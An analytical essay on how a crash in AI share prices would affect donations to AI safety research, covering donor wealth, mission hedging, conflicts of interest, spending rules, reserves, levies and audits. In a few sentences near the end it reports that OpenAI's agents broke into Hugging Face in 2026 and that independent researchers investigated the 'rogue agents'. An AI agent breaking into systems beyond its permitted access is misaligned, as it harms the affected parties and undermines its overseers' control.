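A crash in AI shares would probably reduce donations to safety research well before it made AI any safer. It would make AI safer only if AI companies also slowed their research, and a short slowdown might not make up for the lost donations.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned about such a crash in 2024. Many donors to AI safety held shares in AI companies, and he expected people who had warned about AI to look foolish if those shares collapsed. Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than half in 2018 and again in 2022. From option prices, he estimated about a 15% chance of another fall that large within a year.

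Nvidia has since come very close to one, with its shares falling 49%, from a 52-week high of $243.37 to $124.50 on November 20, 2026, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. They closed at $138.81 on December 4, according to *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026), still 43% below the high. Todd also thought AI companies could trigger a sell-off just by failing to double their revenue in a year, and AI shares fell on December 4 after the report of OpenAI's flat revenue.

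Some of Nvidia's fall had little to do with AI, though. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on November 12 during a scandal over his private life. The shares rose 31.5% on the day the company reinstated him, according to HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*.

### Three kinds of crash

People use "AI crash" to mean a fall in share prices, a cut in what companies invest in AI, or a halt in the improvement of AI systems. Each can happen without the others.

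| Event | Likely effect on risk | Likely effect on safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices fall | Little, unless companies then can't raise money | Donors lose wealth |
| Companies cut AI investment | Slower progress, probably after a delay | Company safety teams may shrink, but computing gets cheaper |
| Capability stops rising | Less danger from future systems, though existing ones can still do harm | Donors and governments may lose interest |

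A share price can halve while the company keeps growing. A simple formula for the price is:

P = D/(r − g)

D is the cash shareholders expect next year, r is the yearly return they want, and g is how fast they expect the cash to grow. If r is 10% and g is 6%, the share is worth 25 times D. If investors lower their growth forecast to 2%, it is worth only 12.5 times D. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly argues that if AI companies' share prices assume extreme growth, slower growth alone can bring them down. Nvidia's shares fell more than 29% from the end of October to November 20 despite strong quarterly results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026).

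Higher interest rates can have the same effect by raising r. Krishna Guha of the investment firm Evercore ISI said the stress in AI shares was "not mostly due to the Fed", but he didn't think it was a coincidence that the Federal Reserve was raising rates at the time. A fall in AI shares is therefore weak evidence about what AI systems will be able to do.

Lower share prices reduce investment mainly at companies that need outside money. A reader commenting on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay urging campaigners to prepare for one, argued that companies can cut model training and research at short notice. Data centres that serve customers cost far more and need years of use to pay for themselves. If that is right, a cash shortage could slow capability research while data centre construction continued.

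Progress could also slow without a crash if spending merely stopped growing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, estimated that the largest training run cost $3–5 million in 2020 and that this rose roughly 300-fold over the next five years. Another rise of that size would bring the cost to about $500 billion in 2030, which he thought technology companies couldn't afford. Slower progress could then discourage investors, forcing companies to cut costs and slowing progress further.

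### What donors would lose

Suppose a donor has $10 billion, with 60% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% of the total each year. If AI shares fall by a fraction a and the donor's other assets by a fraction b, the donor loses this share of their wealth:

L = 0.6a + 0.4b

The last column of the table assumes that the donor has already promised $250 million of the year's money to existing grantees.

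| Hypothetical case | Wealth lost | Annual grants | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 0% | $500 million | $250 million |
| AI shares halve | 30% | $350 million | $100 million |
| AI shares halve, other assets fall by a quarter | 40% | $300 million | $50 million |
| Everything halves | 50% | $250 million | None |

A 30% loss of wealth reduces new grants by 60%, because the donor still has to keep earlier promises. New organisations and first-time applicants would therefore suffer most. The donor could avoid this by paying out 7.1% of the smaller fortune instead of 5%, but the money would run out sooner.

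Todd thought other shares and cryptocurrency would probably fall with AI shares, so donors' wealth might halve. He still expected a milder funding shortage than the one in 2023 after FTX collapsed. Other assets don't always fall with AI shares, however. On December 4 the S&P 500 dropped 1.5% although more of its shares rose than fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026).

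AI shares don't all move together either. That day the data-centre company CoreWeave lost 12.2% and Oracle 9.4%, largely because both depend on OpenAI as a customer. Meta, the original source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost only 0.3%. Anthropic rose 4.1% to a record because investors thought it would gain from OpenAI's weakness, so a safety donor who owned only Anthropic shares would have become richer on one of the worst days of the sell-off. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* quotes an analyst who saw demand shifting between companies rather than collapsing overall.

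A donor who owns shares in only one company takes a large risk. Anthropic's shares rose from below their offer price on November 24 to about $120 on December 3, adding more than $80 billion to the combined value of its founders' pledges and the company's charitable fund. Most of its employees' shares are locked up until spring, so the value of their gifts depends on a price nobody knows yet. KSL cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to planned giving. A crash would shrink that sum before charities had received most of it.

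The greater risk may be that organisations grow in expectation of this money. Coefficient Giving is expanding its grantees this year, partly to prepare them for new donors. If AI shares collapsed before those donors gave, the organisations would have larger payrolls and no new donors to help pay them. Coefficient Giving also invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. This makes it less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but it could become more dependent on AI shares if the new donors work at AI companies.

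Smaller donors may be exposed for a different reason, which is that people who expect AI to become extremely powerful tend to expect AI companies to make a lot of money. The journalist Matthew Yglesias writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026) that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI is mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia". About half of Todd's own share investments were in AI companies when he wrote his warning.

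### Company teams, researchers and computing power

A company short of money might cut its safety team because the team brings in no revenue. But OpenAI was growing when its Superalignment team reportedly couldn't get the chips it had been promised. A company that postponed its largest training runs might have more chips to spare for safety experiments, if it kept the researchers.

A crash would also make it harder for AI companies to keep their safety researchers. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year in salary and another $300,000 in shares. If the shares halve in value before they can be sold, the researcher's pay falls by a quarter to $450,000. A non-profit offering $250,000 then becomes more attractive, if it can still afford to hire. Private companies face a similar problem because their valuations affect both staff pay and their ability to raise money.

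If a developer failed altogether, another company might buy it. Readers of *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* suggested, for example, that Microsoft could absorb OpenAI. The safety staff would probably keep working, but their new managers would not have made them any promises.

Computing would become cheaper if companies had built more data centres than customers needed. If computing prices halved, a safety laboratory that spends half its budget on staff and half on computing could lose a quarter of its funding and still do the same work. The essay predicts that computing would stay cheap for at least three years, roughly the life of the chips.

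Capability researchers could use the same cheap chips. The author worries that, with less pressure to release products, they would look for new AI designs that learn more from less data and computing. If they succeeded, a crash might eventually speed up AI progress. But investors have less reason to fund such work during a slump, and researchers who lose well-paid jobs may leave AI.

### Governments and public opinion

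Todd expected a crash to make new AI policy harder to pass for some years, because the subject would seem less urgent. But much of the recent political interest has causes other than the AI boom. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Derek Thompson (2026) writes that dozens of politicians called for new safety rules after a researcher quit Anthropic over fears about AI. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) says two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. A fall in Nvidia's share price won't necessarily stop people worrying about hacking or electricity bills.

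Investors sold AI shares in November partly because they feared regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. In nine states the current or incoming governor has paused new data centres or promised to, which holds up 41% of those planned in the United States, according to The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet*. The article argues that a bust would give legislators time to write rules.

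A government might instead try to protect the industry. AI investment is now one of the main sources of American economic growth, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the government as society's insurer of last resort. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that the United States lost 6,000 jobs in November. Officials who feared a recession would have reason not to impose new costs on AI companies, even if voters were angry with those companies.

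Todd also feared that the public would see people who had warned about AI as alarmists who fell for another bubble. He didn't think this would be rational, and a crash would hardly change his own view of how much money AI safety needs. How much credibility someone lost should depend on what they had claimed, though newspaper readers may not notice such differences. A crash followed by years of slow progress would count heavily against a confident forecast of superhuman AI by 2027, but much less against someone who had put the chance at 10% and argued that this was enough to justify preparing. In the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one commenter accepted that effective altruists would lose some credibility for overestimating how soon such AI would arrive, but used the same argument to defend their work.

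Researchers themselves might be harder to discourage. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, who were still worried when they were interviewed for a set of MIT Technology Review articles on correcting AI hype.

Some critics think safety warnings helped create the boom. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the biggest effect of these warnings has been to give AI companies more power than they deserve, largely because of promises they haven't kept. He also wants much more work on AI safety, and would even if the danger were 10 or 20 years away. An article in UnHerd raises the question of whether a new round of apocalyptic predictions was partly a last attempt to stop the bubble bursting.

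The criticism is plausible in one respect, since warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity implies that it may also be powerful enough to make a fortune. Yglesias points out that safety advocates and the greatest optimists make almost the same forecast about AI's capabilities. But this doesn't show that investors acted on the warnings. Anthropic's sales explain its valuation more directly, and warnings that lead to regulation can lower share prices, as they may have done in November.

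### Mission hedging

Some safety donors deliberately own AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means investing so that they have more money if the problem they work on gets worse. AI shares probably rise when AI advances quickly and the danger grows, and they fall when progress stalls and donors need the money less. Todd thought this would partly offset the harm from a crash, because timelines to advanced AI would probably be getting longer and the risk would be falling.

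Let M be the donor's money and V the good that each dollar does. The expected good is:

E[MV] = E[M]E[V] + Cov(M, V)

The covariance, Cov(M, V), is positive when the donor tends to be richer in futures where a dollar does more good. Suppose a fast future and a slow one are equally likely, and each dollar does three units of good in the fast future and one in the slow.

| Hypothetical portfolio | Money, fast future | Money, slow future | Expected good |
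|---|---|---|---|
| No AI shares | $150 million | $150 million | 300 million units |
| AI shares that rise in the fast future | $240 million | $60 million | 390 million units |
| AI shares that fall in the fast future | $60 million | $240 million | 210 million units |

The average amount of money is the same in every row. The hedge raises the expected good by 30% if the shares rise in the fast future and lowers it by 30% if they fall. The true gain would be smaller, because a donor who spends more on the same problem eventually has to fund weaker projects.

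*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that the third row is closer to the truth. If AI goes badly wrong, safety researchers will urgently need money just when AI shares may be collapsing. The paper rejects the reply that a fall in AI shares more often means AI has had less effect than people expected, citing technical evidence that it does not specify.

The events of 2026 mostly support the reply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, yet OpenAI later sought funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. AI shares fell months after the break-in, when investors began to doubt that revenue would cover the spending. A far worse accident could affect the market differently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists a catastrophic AI failure and a regulatory shock among the events that could cause a violent fall in the market. AI shares therefore seem a reasonable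 hedge against AI progress that speeds up gradually, but a poor one against a sudden disaster.

Money might also do less good if AI progresses quickly. Critics of Todd's position say AI shares could soar only months before a catastrophe, leaving donors with billions they had no time to spend. If safety research can succeed only when progress is slow, donors should want more money in that scenario and so choose investments that gain when AI shares fall, the opposite of the usual hedge.

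Todd answered that avoiding AI shares could be extremely expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to more than 50%, their shares would do about ten times as well as the whole market. The potential gain is probably smaller now because AI companies already make up much more than 5%. If they made up 25%, growing to 50% would mean doing only twice as well as the market.

### Conflicts of interest

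A donor who owns AI shares loses money if governments stop companies from building more powerful systems. Critics compare this donor to a climate donor who invests in oil. The AI donor might avoid funding campaigns for a pause in AI development, or put off selling shares while they are rising, without noticing the bias.

Keeping the shares in a foundation or a donor-advised fund reduces the donor's personal gain but doesn't remove the conflict, since the donor may still want a larger sum to give away. The arrangements that Moskovitz, Tuna and Coefficient Giving have made for their AI shares deal with direct financial interests, but a donor could still be influenced by friends at AI companies or by the hope that those companies' employees will donate.

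Grantees can also have a conflict of interest, as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that dependence on a funder limits how much an organisation can criticise it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has dealt with that problem, but it still needs companies' permission to examine models before release. A crash might worsen dependence on funders by leaving evaluators with fewer independent donors.

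Selling AI shares would reduce the conflict of interest but wouldn't solve the other problems Todd described. Safety advocates could still look like alarmists after a crash, and the investments donors had bought instead might lose value too.

### Would a crash make AI safer?

*We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that campaigners should treat a crash as an opportunity to press for lasting rules before AI becomes more dangerous. In the author's view, companies with less money and distracted executives would struggle to resist new restrictions, and journalists and the public would turn against them. The author thinks the safety community is badly placed to use this opportunity because many of its members work inside companies and government bodies, and few have experience building broad political coalitions.

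The essay described OpenAI and Anthropic as each losing more than $5 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was losing money more slowly, and it then raised more than $80 billion in its stock-market listing. A crash would weaken Anthropic less than the author expected, though OpenAI has much larger commitments to suppliers. The author also accepts that a crash alone would not stop the companies.

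Others think a crash would change little. Google could keep funding AI research with money from its other businesses. OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build AI as capable as people, so their leaders might continue, though more slowly, perhaps reaching that goal in 2040 instead of 2030. Ruchir Sharma, quoted from Foreign Affairs in The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), expects the damage to be "severe but not permanent", with AI still advancing as the speculation fades.

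But a ten-year delay would be a large change for safety researchers. The length of the delay would depend on how long investment stayed low. Suppose developers will reach some dangerous level of capability when they spend eight times as much on research as they do today, and their spending doubles every year. They would get there in three years. If a crash halved their spending and the yearly doubling then resumed, they would need four years. If spending instead doubled every two years after the crash, they would need eight. Todd guessed that a 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen his timelines by a couple of years. Cheaper computing or better methods could shorten any of these delays.

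The extra time is useful only if somebody can pay researchers to use it. Without a crash, the donor in the earlier example would give $1.5 billion over three years. After losing 30% of their wealth, they would give $1.4 billion over four years or $2.8 billion over eight. With a one-year delay, they would fund slightly less safety research than if there had been no crash, and the delay would have to exceed about 15 months for their total funding to rise. A shorter delay could be enough if salaries and computing costs fell, or if researchers learned more from the better models available in later years.

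## What would make safety funding steadier?

Longer grants and a wider mix of donors would have softened most of the cuts to AI safety funding since 2022. Neither would help much in an AI market crash if the donors all own AI shares. To prepare for that, donors would need wealth outside AI, or governments would have to pay for more of the research.

| Remedy | Protects best against | Main cost | Evidence from other fields |
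|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year grants | A funder's change of mind | Fewer new grants when money falls | Some, from biology |
| Reserves | Gaps of a few months | Money sits unused | Indirect, from late NIH grants |
| Endowments | A donor leaving for good | About $20 of capital for each $1 a year | Universities have used them for centuries |
| More donors | The loss of any one donor | More applications and reports | Laboratories with several grants coped better with delays |
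| Holdings outside AI | An AI crash | Missed gains if AI shares rise | General investment theory, not research funding |
| Government baseline funding | Crashes and donors' changes of mind | Exposure to elections | Cuts to it reduced basic research |
| Levies on developers | Donors' changes of mind | Income falls with the industry | In use in farming, untested for AI safety |
| Paid audits required by law | Donors leaving evaluation | Conflicts of interest, nothing for theory | In use in finance, untested for AI safety |

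### Multi-year grants

Coefficient Giving's new grant to Redwood Research lasts two years. Its grant to Epoch AI lasts three years and is more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four. BlueDot Impact's $25.6 million grant also lasts three years, and Manifund describes it as general support, so BlueDot can decide how to use it. If Coefficient Giving changed its strategy next spring, all three organisations could keep working while they looked for other donors. But the Redwood and BlueDot grants both run out around 2028, so a funding crash that year could hit both organisations.

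A long pledge from a donor gives grantees less security than a long grant. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has promised €50 million for AI safety over three to seven years (GTR Foundation, *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit*, 2026). That averages between about €7 million and €17 million a year. The range lets Beckers give more slowly if his investments do badly, but grantees can't plan on a fixed amount each year.

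Multi-year grants can also make a bust worse for newcomers. Suppose a funder pays for four-year grants in yearly instalments, like the agency in the NIH example, and its budget falls from $100 million to $70 million. It already owes $75 million on old grants, so it can't start any new ones or even pay the old ones in full.

The funder could avoid this by setting aside the full cost of each grant when it makes the award. After the same cut, it could still pay the old grants in full and award $70 million of new four-year grants, paying out $17.5 million of that in the first year. The drawback is that in normal times it would end each year holding $150 million for later instalments.

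There is some evidence from biology that long-term support helps researchers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports its biologists for years at a time, and they have published more highly cited papers than comparable scientists with NIH grants. The institute is also more tolerant of early failure, so the length of its support may not be the main reason for their success.

### Reserves and endowments

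In Tham's study of late NIH renewals, laboratories' spending caught up about nine months after the old grant expired. A reserve of nine months' spending would probably cover a similar delay, but not the loss of a funder. A charity with a yearly budget of $8 million would have to hold back $6 million that it could have spent on research.

An endowment can pay for research indefinitely, but it needs a great deal of capital. At a 5% annual payout, providing $1 billion a year takes $20 billion. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Dustin Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the Good Ventures foundation at about $10 billion more, so endowing the field at its current size would take nearly everything he and Cari Tuna have. Endowing one small group is more realistic. At the same rate, $100 million could provide $5 million a year for a theory group that no company would fund.

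Large endowments for AI already exist, but not for safety research. Fortune (2025) reported that the French government, technology companies and philanthropies were giving $400 million to Current AI, a foundation for "public goods" in AI. An annual payout of 5% would be $20 million.

An endowment also needs a mix of investments. Before Anthropic went public, The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* valued the 5% of its shares going to the company's charitable fund at $75–100 billion. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and $102 billion two weeks later. A fund that size could last for generations, but if it held only Anthropic shares, the amount it could safely give would change from month to month.

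### A spending rule

A donor can smooth grants by basing them on average wealth over several years. If Aₜ is the donor's wealth at the start of year t, a 5% rule with a three-year average gives:

Gₜ = 0.05 × (Aₜ + Aₜ₋₁ + Aₜ₋₂)/3

Suppose a donor has had $10 billion for several years, and investment returns normally replace the 5% they give away each year. At the start of the second year, AI shares halve and the donor loses 30% of their wealth. The table compares this rule with one that pays 5% of current wealth.

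| Year | Wealth, current-value rule | Grants, current-value rule | Wealth, three-year average | Grants, three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $500 million | $10 billion | $500 million |
| 2 | $7 billion | $350 million | $7 billion | $450 million |
| 3 | $7 billion | $350 million | $6.89 billion | $398 million |
| 4 | $7 billion | $350 million | $6.84 billion | $346 million |
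| 5 | $7 billion | $350 million | $6.83 billion | $343 million |
| Total | | $1.9 billion | | $2.04 billion |

The averaging rule replaces one cut of 30% with three cuts of 10–13%. Over five years it provides $137 million more in grants and leaves the donor about $167 million poorer. The difference matters most to new applicants. If the donor has already promised existing grantees $250 million for the second year, the averaging rule leaves $200 million for new grants, compared with $100 million under the current-value rule.

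Averaging slows increases too. If the donor's wealth had doubled to $20 billion instead, grants would have risen to $667 million that year rather than $1 billion. A donor can also abandon the rule when grantees need it most. Many American universities use averages like this one, but after the 2008 financial crisis several paid out less than their own rules called for. No payout rule would have protected the FTX Future Fund's grantees, because there was no money left to pay them.

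Donors who plan to spend everything can ignore such rules if they are willing to spend faster after a loss. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate". Even if they lost a third of their $21 billion, they could give $2 billion a year for seven years with no investment returns. But donors who are able to keep giving may not do so. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area after Meta's shares fell in 2022.

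### More donors, and different ones

Suppose n donors give equal amounts, each donor's giving typically varies by σ from year to year, and any two donors' changes have a correlation of ρ. The variation in their average gift is:

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 12 donors' giving is uncorrelated (ρ = 0), their average gift varies 29% as much as one donor's giving. If they all own AI shares and ρ is 0.8, it varies 90% as much. Adding donors therefore protects a grantee much better against one donor's change of mind than against a crash that makes them all poorer.

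Donors who follow the same advice also tend to leave together. Tuna says many wealthy people no longer want to build their own foundations and strategies, so Coefficient Giving offers them pooled funds and ready-made grants. This brings in money that might otherwise go unspent, but a laboratory could lose several donors at once if Coefficient Giving's staff lost confidence in it.

No single donor dominates the Astralis Foundation, and it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, as well as from governments and political parties active in AI policy. This rule keeps AI companies from influencing its grants and makes Astralis less dependent on their share prices, though some risk remains because donors from other industries can own AI shares too. The rule also means Astralis can't accept gifts from Anthropic's newly rich employees. It had still raised more than $60 million in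 2026 by August, about twice what it raised in its first 18 months.

Coefficient Giving has a rule of donating its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The foundation will therefore bear the risk that the shares fall. But the rule covers only those investments, so a crash could still reduce Coefficient Giving's safety grants by shrinking the fortunes of the people who fund them.

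Foundations whose wealth comes from older industries could do more to steady safety funding, if safety researchers can persuade them to contribute. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, belongs to Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of foundations that wants people rather than technology companies to shape AI, though the coalition's aims are much broader than safety research. Donors who move their investments out of AI would get similar protection from an AI bust but lose the benefits of mission hedging.

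### Governments, levies and audits

Governments can keep paying during a crash because they collect taxes from the whole economy. Canada and Germany are giving C$300 million, probably more than US$200 million, to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit to build an AI system that can monitor other AI systems. The award is larger than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, and it seems safer than money from a single government, since an election in one country wouldn't directly affect the other's share. In return, LawZero will open an office in Berlin and base its computing in Canada, which may not be the cheapest way to do the research.

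Government bodies also have weaknesses. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says political support for maintaining Britain's AI Security Institute has weakened. Alexander Berger, CEO of Coefficient Giving, said in an interview that he thinks government institutes have struggled to keep their staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He sees philanthropy as a way to train people whom regulators could hire later.

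A levy would require AI developers to pay for safety research. Australian farmers already pay levies on what they sell to support agricultural research, and their government also contributes. A levy of 0.1% on the roughly $730 billion that the four largest technology companies plan to spend on capital projects this year would raise $730 million. The voluntary fund described in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* raised a little over $10 million in total, some of it from philanthropists.

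If AI companies halved their capital spending in a crash, income from a levy on that spending would halve too. Income from a levy on revenue would probably fall less, because customers would keep paying for the systems they already use. A government could also save part of the income during a boom, though ministers might then spend the savings on something else.

Laws could require developers to pay for independent audits. Donors now fund some of this work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood the $36 million grant in November 2025. If developers had to pay for such investigations, evaluators would need fewer donations, and donors could spend the money on research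 that nobody will buy.

Financial audits are a useful precedent because the law requires them, which keeps demand steady. But an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid offending the client. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee itself. The GTR Foundation notes that Anthropic has promised independent evaluators permanent access comparable to that of its employees. Anthropic made the promise voluntarily, so evaluators can't rely on it as they could on a law.

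### Spend now or save?

Reserves, endowments and spending rules all delay some spending, and Coefficient Giving's case for expanding in September 2026 is largely an argument against delay. If very advanced AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to grow, a dollar given now is worth more to them than one given in two years. Tuna regrets a similar delay in another field. In 2019, Coefficient Giving identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund, then waited for more data while children continued to suffer permanent harm.

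Another reason to spend early is that many new donors are expected. Transformer reported the reasoning of Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity: if Anthropic's employees are about to give large sums to the same charities, other people's donations are worth more now than they will be later.

Suppose a donor can give a dollar today or keep it for a year in safe bonds that earn a return of r. Let h be the chance that very advanced AI arrives in the meantime and makes the money useless for safety research. Let v be the good a dollar does next year compared with today. Saving is better if:

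(1 + r)(1 − h)v > 1

If r is 4% and h is 10%, saving makes sense when v is above 1.07. If h is 30%, v has to be above 1.37. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a crash that makes each dollar 50% more useful because other donors have disappeared, and that a dollar stays equally useful if there is no crash. Then v is 1.125, which is enough to justify saving when h is 10% but not when it is 30%. If new donors arrive whenever there is no crash and make each dollar 20% less useful, v drops to 0.975, and saving is a mistake even if h is only 5%.

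The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the new money arrives. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" how large it will become, because Anthropic's donors each make their own decisions.

If the money doesn't come, the organisations that grew fastest will be in the most trouble. BlueDot grew from 6 people to 20 in six months and plans to have about 50 within another year. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Suppose a charity has $10 million in the bank and each employee costs $250,000 a year. Its money would last two years with 20 employees but less than ten months with 50. Scientists found NIH grants much harder to get when the agency's budget merely stopped growing.

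Some organisations are preparing to grow without depending on one rich donor. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose charity funds research on wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expects mid-sized donors to be especially important.

Coefficient Giving's argument seems strongest for work that produces results quickly, such as testing current models or investigating an incident. It is a weaker reason to hire permanent staff. The argument also doesn't show that every donor should spend quickly. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half the field's money and is spending fast, so a smaller donor might do more good by saving some money for a year when Coefficient Giving has to cut back.

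Funders can also reduce the danger by telling grantees which increases are temporary. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving described its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommended charities as a one-off surge. A safety lab that knew its increase was temporary could spend the money on computing or short projects instead of hiring people it might soon have to lay off.
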